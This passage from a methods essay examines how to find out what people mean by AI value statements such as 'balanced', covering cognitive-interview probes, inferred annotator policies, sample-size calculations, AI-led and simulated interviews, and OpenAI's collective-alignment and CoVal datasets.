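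These findings count against some of the probes suggested earlier for the balance statement. An interviewer who asks "What does 'balanced' mean to you in this sentence?" may be probing a term that the participant has shown no trouble with. Under the restricted method, the interviewer would have waited for the bookkeeper to hesitate, and might have learned nothing from him because he pressed "Agree" almost at once. Developers most need to hear from confident readers who understand a statement in an unexpected way, so it makes sense to keep the probe and accept some false alarms.

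It also helps that the developer wants to know how people read the sentence, not whether they had "problems" with it. The bookkeeper had no difficulty with the sentence but read it differently from the drafter. Coders may find it easier to agree about a reading than about a difficulty. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Its coders classified whether participants accepted a given reading, accepted it along with others, rejected it, or offered a different one, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.83.

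The same experiment measured how easily an interviewer can lead someone to report a reading the interviewer suggested. Its 45 draft survey questions were mostly about family, gender roles and cultural values. The researchers randomly assigned participants to open or directive probes and analysed 67 of the interviews. One survey question asked how important it is that people are judged by their own actions rather than their relatives'. The open probe was "who were you picturing doing the judging?" The directive probe asked whether the participant had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers, a reading the researchers chose because they considered it unlikely.

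| Response to the probe | Directive probes | Open probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the unlikely reading as their only one | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it along with another reading | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different reading | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Only said no | 41.6% | not possible |

People with less education were more suggestible. With directive probes, those without a bachelor's degree accepted the unlikely reading 53% of the time, compared with 31% for graduates. With open probes, the two groups hardly differed. A public consultation tries to include people of every educational level, so directive probes would distort some endorsers' answers more than others' and make the drafter's reading look more popular than it is.

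In 1997, Willis and Schechter tested whether what people say in cognitive interviews holds up outside them, in a study that Conrad and Blair describe. They used interviews to predict how five survey questions would perform, then gave the original wording to one sample in the field and the revised wording to another. The answers supported the predictions for four questions and partly supported the prediction for the fifth.

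This is encouraging, but five questions is a small sample, and the result may partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the revisions. Votes can't provide a field test for value statements, so the closest equivalent would be to use the interviews to predict how a larger group will sort model responses, and then check those predictions.

### Inferring the rules from the labels

If people's explanations are this unreliable, a developer might prefer not to ask for them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, take this approach with annotators, the people or models that label responses as safe or unsafe. They cite Nisbett and Wilson as a reason not to rely on annotators' own accounts, and instead infer each annotator's implicit rules from the labels, using what they call Annotator Policy Models.

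They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list safety-relevant words and phrases from a safety dataset called BeaverTails. After they removed near-duplicates and grouped similar items (*bullets* and *gunpowder* became *ammunition*), 483 concepts remained. An embedding model, which converts text to numbers so that a computer can compare meanings, then marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average.

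The concepts are meant to be plain facts about the text, such as "mentions a weapon". "Mentions a weapon in a harmful way" doesn't qualify, because annotators may disagree about what is harmful. If two annotators' models differ, the difference should then come from how the annotators judge the facts.

The researchers fit one of two simple kinds of model to each annotator's labels. The first adds up evidence:

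P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ)), with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the text contains concept *j* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ⱼ is the weight this annotator seems to give the concept, and *b* sets the starting point. No weight can be negative, so a concept can only make a text look less safe. The researchers wanted this constraint to rule out silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food".

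The other kind is a list of rules, each joining concepts with "and". The model predicts "unsafe" if a text satisfies any rule. In an invented example, an annotator's list might contain "mentions a drug AND gives a recipe" and "mentions a weapon AND names a target". A person can read such a list and compare it with somebody else's.

Most of the testing used five language models as annotators. The paper's summary gives an accuracy above 80%, but the detailed results are more mixed. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the weighted models predicted 73% to 82% of the language models' labels, and the rule lists predicted 71% to 83%. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the ranges were 74% to 79% for the weighted models and 76% to 80% for the rule lists. The highest figures, 90% and 91%, were for BeaverTails' original human labels.

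Accuracy can also be misleadingly high for a model that usually predicts "safe", since it will match most of the annotator's "safe" labels. For one of the language models, the rule list identified only 47% of the BeaverTails responses that the annotator had called unsafe, so it left out a good deal of the annotator's policy.

The researchers also checked whether the method could recover a difference they had planted. They told GPT-4o to label as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The features found only in Alice's inferred model concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's concerned weapons.

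A harder test is whether the inferred rules describe what drives the labels. The researchers took a text that an annotator had labelled unsafe, found the concepts that the inferred model relied on, and had GPT-4o edit the text slightly to remove them. If those concepts mattered to the annotator, the annotator should now call the text safe. The inferred models and the annotators agreed on a majority of the edited texts. Some edits were poor, though, and only added a note that the description was fictional.

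This is better evidence than accuracy, because a rule can predict labels well even if it is based on something that merely tends to accompany the real reason. But it requires annotators who are available to label the edited texts. The researchers ran the method on language models, so it may not describe people equally well.

### What 123 people seemed to be rating

Oesterling and colleagues then used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot, giving 43,050 overall ratings. The users often tried to provoke the chatbot, and the raters judged whether its response was safe. Safety experts supplied reference ratings. The researchers added concepts describing what each party did, such as "model: asks a follow-up question", and inferred a list of rules for each rater. They then looked for rules in these lists that were missing from a list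 inferred from the experts' ratings.

The researchers found that some raters called a conversation unsafe if the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. They consider this a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Some also thought that follow-up questions about harmful topics encouraged the user to continue. The researchers attribute these last two objections to ambiguity in the policy, which didn't say whether changing the subject or asking a question was good enough.

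They also compared groups of raters, using a model of each group's majority verdict. One rule, which appeared for Millennials but not for older raters, flagged responses where the chatbot was kind and changed the subject after a false claim came up. In the conversation behind this rule, a user insisted that the earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Most Millennials rated this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

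To check that such rules reflected real disagreement, the researchers took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe. They calculated the share of these conversations that the first group's distinctive rules flagged but the rules common to both groups did not. The distinctive rules tended to apply where the groups disagreed, although less so for white raters than for others. Most groups also had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had called safe, and a majority vote would hide those objections. The researchers warn against using group results to predict what an individual thinks.

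These findings are useful and required no interviews. But the labels alone don't fully support the names that the researchers give the patterns. Take a rater who marks a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive and the chatbot stayed friendly. She may have thought she was meant to rate the whole conversation, or she may have understood the task and believed that staying friendly towards an abusive user is unsafe. Both would produce the same label and the same inferred rule. The developer should clarify the instructions in the first case, but that would change nothing in the second. Someone could find out which it was by asking her what she was rating.

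Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree on but not why, and they suggest collecting explanations. They also say that the distinction between an ambiguous policy and a real difference in values is often unclear, because clarifying a policy can require choosing between values.

The method would need some changes to work for balance. It treats a response as acceptable unless it contains something bad, which suits safety. But an unbalanced response often fails because of what it leaves out, so the concept list would need entries such as "omits the main opposing argument". The method also can't detect concepts that aren't on the list. Without an entry for loaded wording, the inferred rules could not show that people objected to "industry shills", however many did. The bookkeeper raised loaded wording himself, before it was on any list.

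The participants in the sugary drinks example sorted only six responses, and many different rules could produce the same six verdicts. Each DICES rater judged 350 conversations, but asking 24 endorsers to judge 350 responses each would mean 8,400 judgments. By the end, their idea of balance might come more from the task than from what they thought when they voted.

### Checking an explanation against new cases

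A participant's explanation can narrow down the possible rules, and their verdicts on further cases can show whether the explanation was any good. The interviewer could combine the two like this:

1. The participant votes and sorts a few model responses without explaining anything.
2. The interviewer asks what made them sort the responses that way and what "balanced" covers.
3. An analyst writes down how the explanation implies they will sort some new responses.
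4. The participant sorts the new responses, some of which differ from earlier ones in a single feature.

The bookkeeper said that he objects to loaded words and doesn't want weak cases padded. The analyst would predict that he accepts a plainly worded response with six arguments on one side and one on the other. For the single-feature test, the interviewer could replace "industry shills" with "drinks companies" and change nothing else. If he rejects the first version and accepts the second, the interviewer has good reason to believe him about loaded words. If he rejects both, something else bothers him, and the interviewer can ask what. Oesterling and colleagues ran the same check on language models, except that here the rule comes from the participant.

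Nisbett and Wilson would object that a successful prediction may only show that the bookkeeper has a plausible theory of what people like him think. Swapping explanations between participants would test this. Suppose that 24 people each sort eight new responses, and their own explanations predict 150 of the 192 verdicts (78%). If explanations borrowed at random from other participants predict only 134 (70%), people's accounts contain something specific to them. If the borrowed explanations predict the verdicts just as well, the interviews have revealed little about individuals, but they may still have revealed a reading that most participants share, which can be used to build a criterion.

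When a participant's verdicts contradict their explanation, the interviewer should show them the conflict and let them revise either one. Both the original verdict and the revision are worth recording. Someone drafting a criterion should usually give the verdicts more weight than the explanation, because a grader will have to judge responses like the ones the participant judged. But the explanation may be the only evidence of what a verdict was about.

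Explaining could also change participants' later verdicts, as it seems to have done with the jam. Someone who has just said that loaded words matter may start looking for them. To measure this, the developer could have a random half of the participants sort every response before explaining anything. If the two halves sort the later responses differently, the developer should rely on the half that sorted first.

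## How many interviews are needed, with whom, and can software conduct them?

A single interview like the bookkeeper's can't show how common his reading is, and a dozen more would help only a little. If 3 out of 15 randomly chosen endorsers read the statement as he did, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all endorsers would run from about 4% to 48%.

In guidelines from the University of Michigan, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that cognitive interviews are not usually suitable for statistical estimates. They repeat the common advice to hold between 5 and 15 interviews per round, and recommend at least two rounds. A study of this size is meant to discover the different ways people interpret a statement, so it matters how many interpretations it is likely to miss.

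### The chance of meeting a reading

Suppose a share *p* of endorsers hold a particular reading, such as that balance means strictly equal time. The chance that a randomly chosen endorser doesn't hold it is 1 − *p*. If the developer picks *n* people independently, the chance that none of them holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one person who does is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

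If 10% of endorsers hold the reading, 15 interviews have a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and 29 have a 95% chance.

This assumes that the interview always brings the reading out. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, add a detection rate *d*, which is the chance that an interview reveals a problem when the participant has it. They had faulty survey questions in mind, but the same reasoning works for readings. Each interview now reveals the reading with probability *dp*, so:

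P = 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of interviews needed for a chosen P, rounded up:

*n* = log(1 − P) / log(1 − *dp*)

| Share holding the reading | Chance of finding it in 15 interviews, if always noticed | Interviews for a 95% chance | Chance in 15 interviews, if noticed half the time | Interviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | 9 | 91% | 19 |
| 20% | 96% | 14 | 79% | 29 |
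| 10% | 79% | 29 | 54% | 59 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 | 32% | 119 |

If an interviewer notices a reading only half the time it comes up, the chance of finding it is the same as for a reading that is half as common but always noticed. Blair and Conrad expect detection to be harder when people misunderstand a question without realising it. Most misunderstandings of value statements are probably of this kind, so a developer should assume that *d* is well below 1.

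Improving the interview, with targeted probes and a sorting task, may be cheaper than holding twice as many.

Some people may hold a reading even if it never comes up in the interviews. *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires* (Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2014) calculates how common a problem could be when nobody reports it. If it doesn't come up in 15 interviews, it could still affect up to 18% of people (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With 30 interviews, the limit falls to 10%. The paper also calculates how many interviews it takes to hear about a problem twice, since a team may not want to rewrite a question because of one person. If a problem affects 10% of people, a team needs 22 interviews for a 90% chance of hearing about it at least once, and 38 for the same chance of hearing about it at least twice. All these figures assume that an interview always reveals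 a problem if the participant has it. Perneger and colleagues recommend 30 interviews as a default.

### What 90 interviews found

Blair and Conrad also used real interviews to test how sample size affects the number of problems found. They took 60 questions from established surveys and damaged the wording of each one. Ten interviewers, who didn't know about the damage, then interviewed nine people each in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Two coders working together found 210 different problems in the 90 interviews. To simulate smaller studies, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 5, 10, 15 and so on from the 90 interviews, and counted how many of the 210 problems each sample contained.

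On average, 5 interviews found 47 problems (22% of the total) and 15 found about 94 (45%). It took 20 interviews to find half of the problems and 50 to find 80%. Small samples found a larger share of the problems that three experts rated as serious. But even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious problems had less than a 50% chance of being found.

These results probably make small samples look worse than they are. Some of the 210 problems may have been false alarms, which coders and interviewers produce quite often, and most small samples will "miss" a false alarm that occurs in only one interview. The interviews also covered 60 questions in an average of 34 minutes, whereas an interviewer who spends an hour on five or six value statements can examine each one much more closely. The experts also didn't agree closely about which problems were serious.

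Cibelli Hibben and de Jong prefer a few careful interviews to an impressive number, such as 50, that yield little of value. But even careful interviews can't reveal an interpretation that nobody in the sample holds. Thirty endorsers seems a reasonable target for a value statement. If 10% of endorsers hold an interpretation, an interviewer who always notices it has a 96% chance of finding it in 30 interviews, and one who notices it half the time has about a 79% chance.

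### Endorsers, opponents and people who skipped

These 30 should be people who voted for the statement, so the consultation has to record how each person voted and ask for permission to contact them again.

The developer should interview endorsers from each Polis opinion group. Suppose the smaller of two groups contains a quarter of the endorsers, and a fifth of the endorsers in that group take "all sides" to mean views that newspapers ignore, while nobody in the larger group does. Only 5% of all endorsers then hold this reading, so 15 interviews with randomly chosen endorsers have a 54% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is 96% if all 15 come from the smaller group. Sampling this way distorts how common the reading appears overall, but 15 interviews are too few to estimate that even with random sampling.

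Blair and Conrad suggest working in rounds, so the team can use the findings from each round to choose participants for the next. Perneger and colleagues recommend looking for people who are likely to have trouble with the wording, such as members of cultural minorities and people with less education. They also suggest choosing introspective participants, which would raise the detection rate. But introspective people may read a sentence more carefully than most voters did, so it would be unwise to rely on them alone.

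A few interviews with people who rejected the statement are also worthwhile. Someone may have pressed "Disagree" because they thought the AI would have to give hoaxes equal time. This person reads the statement as the drafter of the criterion did, and many endorsers would share their objection, but from the vote alone the developer would take them for an opponent of balance. People who pressed "Pass / Unsure" may have noticed an ambiguity that everyone else missed. The developer should keep these readings separate from the endorsers' readings, because they show what the words can mean, not what the endorsers meant.

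A study of the balance statement could run like this:

1. Interview 12 endorsers, six chosen at random from each of two opinion groups.
2. Interview eight people who rejected or skipped the statement, and add probes and vignettes for any new readings.
3. Interview 18 more endorsers, mostly from whichever group gave the more varied readings in the first round.

Only the probes and vignettes should change between rounds. The value statement stays the same, because the endorsers have already voted on it.

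At Willis's estimate of three hours' work per interview, these 38 interviews would take 114 hours. Covering all 75 principles in the public constitution would take about 1,700 hours if each session covered five principles. A large AI company could manage that much work, but the time required explains why people look for faster methods.

### Written probes for a thousand voters

Web probing is the cheapest option. People answer a question in an online survey, then explain on the next screen what they took a word in it to mean. Everyone sees the same probe, no interviewer can influence the answer, and a thousand people can respond in a day. But the survey misses people who aren't online, some respondents leave the probe blank, and nobody can follow up on a one-word answer such as "fair".

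Katharina Meitinger and Dorothée Behr in 2016, and Timo Lenzner and Cornelia Neuert in 2017, compared written probes with face-to-face cognitive interviews. Both pairs found a good deal of overlap in what the two methods uncovered, so it is reasonable to interview a small sample first and then use written probes with a large one.

Researchers at the US National Center for Health Statistics hold cognitive interviews to learn how people interpret a question, then use those interpretations as the answer options for a closed probe in a web survey. For the balance statement, the probe might ask, "When you voted, which of these did you have in mind, if any?" The options could include neutral wording, fairness between the main parties, equal space for each side, and space in proportion to the evidence.

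If 20% of 1,000 randomly chosen endorsers tick "equal space", the 95% interval is about 17.5% to 22.5%, much narrower than the 4% to 48% from 15 interviews. But a list of options can suggest ideas people didn't have before, much as a directive probe does. So the list should include "I didn't think about it in that much detail" and a decoy that nobody mentioned in the interviews. If 8% tick the decoy, 10% for "equal space" is weak evidence that people had it in mind. The developer could also give a random half of the sample an empty text box before they see the list, to find out how many mention equal space unprompted.

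The best time for these probes is during the consultation. The platform could show one probe to a random tenth of voters just after they vote on a statement, while they may still remember what they had in mind.

### Interviews led by a language model

A language model can ask follow-up questions where a web form can't. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or a small, locally hosted language model. The interviews were about seeking help with their studies, and the analysis covers 41 of them.

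| | Language model | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The model collected more text because it asked more than twice as many questions. It took about 3 seconds to produce a follow-up, while the human interviewers took about 39 to read an answer and type one. People gave the human interviewers longer answers, but this difference could be due to chance. The study found no clear difference in specificity, though it was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale.

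The skipped questions suggest that some people try less hard for a machine or get tired of its probing. The researchers could not tell which. They also had to discard all four of the model's interviews from the first day because it had repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages. Current models are far more capable than the one they used, but someone should still read the first transcripts before the software interviews hundreds more people.

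In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), only 13 of 66 respondents said the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had helped them give more detailed answers. Nineteen found the questions too generic, and 19 said the interviewer was not sensitive enough to their answers. This is a serious weakness for a cognitive interview, which relies mainly on follow-ups to find out what people meant. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes them as most useful where follow-up questions are not pivotal.

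Newer systems try to probe better. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, describe an interviewer that simulates how the conversation might continue and favours the questions that promise the most. It scores an interview like this:

U = α*C* − β*L* + γ*E*

*C* is how well the interview covers the planned topics, *L* is the burden on the participant (in practice, mostly the number of questions), and *E* is how much the interview covers relevant subjects that the participant raised and the researchers had not planned. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each. A developer studying a value statement would want a high γ, because the most valuable readings are those nobody on the team thought of.

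Anugraha and colleagues randomly assigned 70 people from seven professions to SparkMe or to another AI interviewer, MimiTalk. Participants rated SparkMe higher for depth (4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.09) and for adapting to their answers (4.09 compared with 3.49). Experts in qualitative research read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them, and rated SparkMe's probing higher (3.85 compared with 2.70). They rated SparkMe lower for letting participants give their own account (3.75 compared with 4.20), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not compare either system with a human interviewer, and Anugraha and colleagues say that human interviewers remain the gold standard.

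They also checked the interviews for leading questions and found very few with either system. But a question that is harmless in an interview about someone's job can ruin one about what a word means. In one test with a simulated participant who works in law, SparkMe asks the participant to think of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning". The reply begins, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". A real person might have resisted the phrase, but if an interviewer suggests "equal time" and the participant repeats it, the developer hasn't learned how the participant read the statement.

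A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the software may say. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewing platform that can ask the main questions word for word while a language model writes the follow-ups. The platform can also rephrase the main questions to fit the conversation, but rephrasing has to be off for a cognitive interview, because a model that explains "balanced" in other words has replaced the sentence under test. The follow-ups could also come from an approved list, with the model choosing only which one to ask and when, much as a human interviewer does with conditional probes.

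These studies are about people's work, education and experiences, so they don't show how well software can find out how someone interprets a sentence. A developer could test that fairly cheaply by randomly assigning endorsers to a human or an AI interviewer with the same script. Coders who didn't know which kind of interviewer was used would list the interpretations in each transcript. The developer could then compare how many different interpretations each kind of interviewer found, and how well participants' explanations predicted their sorting of new responses.

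### When the developer's own model asks the questions

Anthropic (2025) built an interviewing tool on Claude and used it to ask 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and about 97% did the same for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. These ratings suggest that people will put up with such interviews, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy, because someone can enjoy a conversation with an interviewer who has misunderstood them. Anthropic didn't compare the tool with human interviewers or report how many people gave up partway.

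The tool can reach many people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic says these interviews help shape how it builds Claude.

If Claude interviewed people about Claude's own principles, Anthropic would have a conflict of interest, because it would be cheaper and less embarrassing for the company to find that its criteria already match what the public meant. This can affect the results even if nobody cheats, because Anthropic chooses the probes and decides when to stop and which readings count as different.

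Another problem is that a model trained on a principle has, in effect, been trained on somebody's reading of it, and may default to that reading when it chooses a follow-up. Anthropic's tool also drafts the interview plan and helps to analyse the transcripts, with human researchers involved at both stages. If the model takes balance to mean two sides, that reading could shape the probes it writes, how it interprets the answers, and how it summarises them.

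Participants may also hold back. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its AI-run interviews that people knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed their answers. Some people may feel rude telling Claude that its idea of respect is condescending, while others may find this easier to say to software than to a person. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for value statements.

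An outside organisation could run the interviews using another company's model, without giving the model the draft criterion. This would remove the financial interest, but perhaps not the shared assumptions, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text. So people should also conduct some of the interviews and code a sample of the rest. Publishing the transcripts also lets outsiders look for readings the developer missed. Anthropic did this, with participants' consent, for its 1,250 interviews.

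### Simulated participants

Some researchers have a language model play the participant. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes a study by Adhikari and colleagues that simulated cognitive interviews to adapt American survey questions for other populations, such as South Africans. According to the review, the study revealed both promise and pitfalls.

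Simulated participants are useful for rehearsal. Gårdhus and colleagues include them in their platform so researchers can try out an interview before any real person sees it. A developer could use them to catch a confusing instruction or a mistake in a vignette. They can also produce interpretations the team hadn't considered, which the interviewer can then listen for.

But a model's answers are not evidence of what endorsers meant. A model told to answer as a 58-year-old bookkeeper produces what such a person might plausibly say, based on its training and the prompt. It has no information about whether the people who pressed "Agree" were thinking of cable news. Many of them may have been, but the developer can only find that out by asking them.

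The detection formula leads to the same conclusion, because it relies on each interview being a new draw from the people who endorsed the statement. Simulated interviews are not draws from that group, so even a thousand of them add nothing to *n*. If the model has not produced a reading that 10% of endorsers hold, a thousand more runs may not produce it either.

The results could also be circular. If a language model drafts the criterion, similar models simulate the endorsers, and another grades the responses, their outputs may agree because the models all interpret "balanced" the same way. Even excellent agreement would not show the developer whether the public shares that interpretation.

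Researchers could place some trust in a simulation that correctly predicted the results of real interviews before they took place. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this kind of preregistered test to survey questions. Even if a simulation passed, researchers would need real endorsers to check it again on statements unlike those it had been tested on.

People taking part from home can also introduce simulated answers into a study by pasting in a chatbot's responses. Guven and colleagues avoided this by having everyone take part on site. An online study of value statements is especially vulnerable, because chatbots fluently answer questions like "What does 'balanced' mean to you?"

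## Which AI projects have asked people what they meant?

Searches of the published literature found no study that used cognitive interviews to learn what people meant by AI principles they endorsed. A company could have held such interviews without publishing them, or a paper could describe the method under another name. Several projects have used parts of the method, and OpenAI has been fairly open about a part it left out.

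### OpenAI collected reasons but didn't check its interpretation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that began with concrete cases instead of value statements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, with four possible responses to each request. For each request, they ranked the responses, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI picked requests where people might reasonably disagree about the best response, and generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions. The exercise resembled a sorting task with written explanations.

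OpenAI compared people's preferences among AI responses with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants didn't have to read the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by how well they followed it, and on average people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

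This doesn't show that 80% of people would read the Spec as OpenAI does. The reasoning model had to interpret the Spec before it could rank responses, and OpenAI gives an example of a sentence that can be read in more than one way: "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." Different readings lead to different rankings. A participant and the model can also prefer the same response for different reasons.

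OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher studied what participants had said and drafted proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. In the other, a reasoning model also drafted the proposals, and OpenAI selected the ones that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants' rankings.

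Written explanations are much better evidence than votes alone. But people were explaining a ranking in one conversation, and they seldom say where else their reason applies. Suppose someone preferred a response about a tax because "it gave me both sides". Neither the researcher nor the reasoning model can infer from this whether the person would also want both sides on vaccines, but an interviewer would ask.

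OpenAI acknowledges that finding out for certain would require asking people directly about a proposed change and its effects on the model. It also lists as a limitation that it didn't check its final proposals with participants. So the survey had concrete cases and reasons, but it lacked verbal probes, and participants had no chance to say that a proposal misrepresented what they meant.

The company could check its own meaning more easily than the participants'. During internal review, it had access to what it calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation" of the Spec, presumably from people who knew what its writers meant. Participants could also be asked what they meant, since they were about as easy to reach as any survey panel.

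### CoVal filtered out the unclear answers

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the criteria from this survey as a dataset in *CoVal* (January 2026). For each request, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). They could also add their own criteria, but other participants didn't see these, so only the person who wrote each one rated it.

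Language models then removed criteria that were just comments such as "+1", had little to do with the request, or seemed ambiguous, too subjective or contradictory. This left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

One example of a contradictory criterion was "be neutral and take a position on one side". The person who wrote it may have wanted the AI to describe both sides in neutral language and then say which one has better evidence. In the invented exercise about sugary drinks, 17 of 24 people thought a similar response followed the balance principle. An interviewer could have cleared up the writer's meaning with one question. Filtering makes sense for someone who needs a tidy dataset, but it removes some of the people whose meaning is most in doubt.

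Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per request. They used language models to rewrite and merge the original criteria, with some human review. They publish both versions for a request about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and comparing the two shows how merging can affect a view about balance.

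One of the original criteria requires the response to "stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. Another calls for the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion", which suggests that the response should reach one. The core version calls for thorough pros and cons "to let the user form their own conclusion", much as a third original criterion did. But it drops both the exception for overwhelming evidence and the suggestion that the response should reach a conclusion. Anthropic's researchers changed the public's statements about balance in a similar way when merging them.

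In another request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion is that the response should have a "neutral, non-judgmental tone that avoids expressing personal opinions". Another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships have the same moral and social standing as heterosexual ones. The researchers meant the core criteria to be compatible, and these two are compatible if "neutral" is only about tone, but they conflict if it means taking no side on the moral question. A rater who gave the first criterion an 8 could have had either meaning in mind.

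### Predicting a ranking is not the same as capturing a meaning

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria predict which responses people prefer. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds this amount to its score:

contribution = *r* × *n*^(1/4)

Here *r* is the criterion's average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person rated 9 adds 9 points, while one that 16 people rated 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score. For the core version, the score is the share of criteria the response meets.

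In the follow-up study, 982 people ranked new sets of three responses to some of the requests. Each set contained the original participants' favorite response and two rewrites of it by a language model. One rewrite was meant to meet more of the criteria, and the other to be clearer and more helpful in general.

| What the score had to predict | Full version | Core version | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
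| Which of two responses one person preferred, in the follow-up | A little over 60% | A little over 60% | 50% |
| The crowd's overall order, in the follow-up | 75% of pairs | 76% of pairs | 50% |
| The crowd's overall order, in the original survey | 61% of pairs | 58% of pairs | 50% |

Individuals are harder to predict than the crowd, partly because they disagree with one another and no single score can match them all. The figures for the original survey are surprisingly low, given that the people who ranked those responses also supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because the original used four responses with a wider range of scores. Even so, the 61% figure is relevant to anyone quoting the 75%.

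Even a much higher figure wouldn't establish content validity. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, treat content validity and predictive validity as separate questions. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something related to the concept, and it can do that while missing much of the concept itself.

Suppose people judge balance entirely by whether the wording is loaded, and a developer has 100 pairs of responses. In 80 of them, the response with less loaded wording also divides its space more equally. A criterion about equal space would predict 80 of the 100 choices, a higher rate than CoVal's, even though nobody cares about space. A model trained on this criterion might well learn to give two sides equal space while calling one "reformers" and the other "extremists".

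The CoVal participants ranked responses by overall preference, not by how well each response followed a principle. People want responses to be useful and pleasant to read as well as balanced, so a criterion can capture exactly what they mean by "balance" and still predict their rankings poorly.

The follow-up study would have been a good chance to ask people what they had meant. Of its 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original survey, and the researchers gave them only conversations they had already rated. The researchers could have shown each of these people the core criteria for one of those conversations and asked whether anything important was missing or wrong. They could also have asked anyone whose criterion had been filtered out as unclear to explain it.

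### A clear principle can still mean different things to different people

Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for building a constitution from people's stated reasons, was motivated by the same worry about guessing what people meant. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase the question in English, seemed a little snarky. Without that explanation, it would be easy to infer that the annotator likes detail.

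The researchers took reasons like this from a dataset of people's choices between pairs of responses. A language model rewrote each reason as a general principle, an algorithm grouped similar principles, and a language model summarised the most central ones in each group. The researchers kept the summaries that best predicted people's choices. They added principles drawn from PRISM, whose participants had described in their own words how AI should behave. The constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

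Bell and colleagues then recruited 101 people to compare the new constitution with one that a language model had inferred from the choices alone. Of the 51 who compared the two as a whole, 41 personally preferred the new one. But the new constitution drew on both the reasons and the PRISM statements, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

The other 50 people rated individual principles. In one item, they rated how far they agreed that "the wording and intent of the principle are interpretable and unambiguous". The new principles averaged 4.02 out of 5, and the ones inferred from choices 4.18. The difference was within the margin of error, so the method didn't noticeably improve clarity, but both scores look reassuringly high.

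Clarity ratings shouldn't reassure a developer much. People usually call a sentence clear if a meaning comes to mind at once, but they can't know whether everyone else thought of the same meaning. If all 50 people gave "Act impartially and without bias" a perfect 5 for clarity, half of them could still think it requires neutral wording and the other half that it requires equal space. The question about smoking 100 cigarettes would probably have scored well too.

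A low clarity score is more useful than a high one, because someone who finds a principle confusing has noticed a problem. Developers could use low scores to decide which principles to interview people about first, as long as they also include some principles with high scores.

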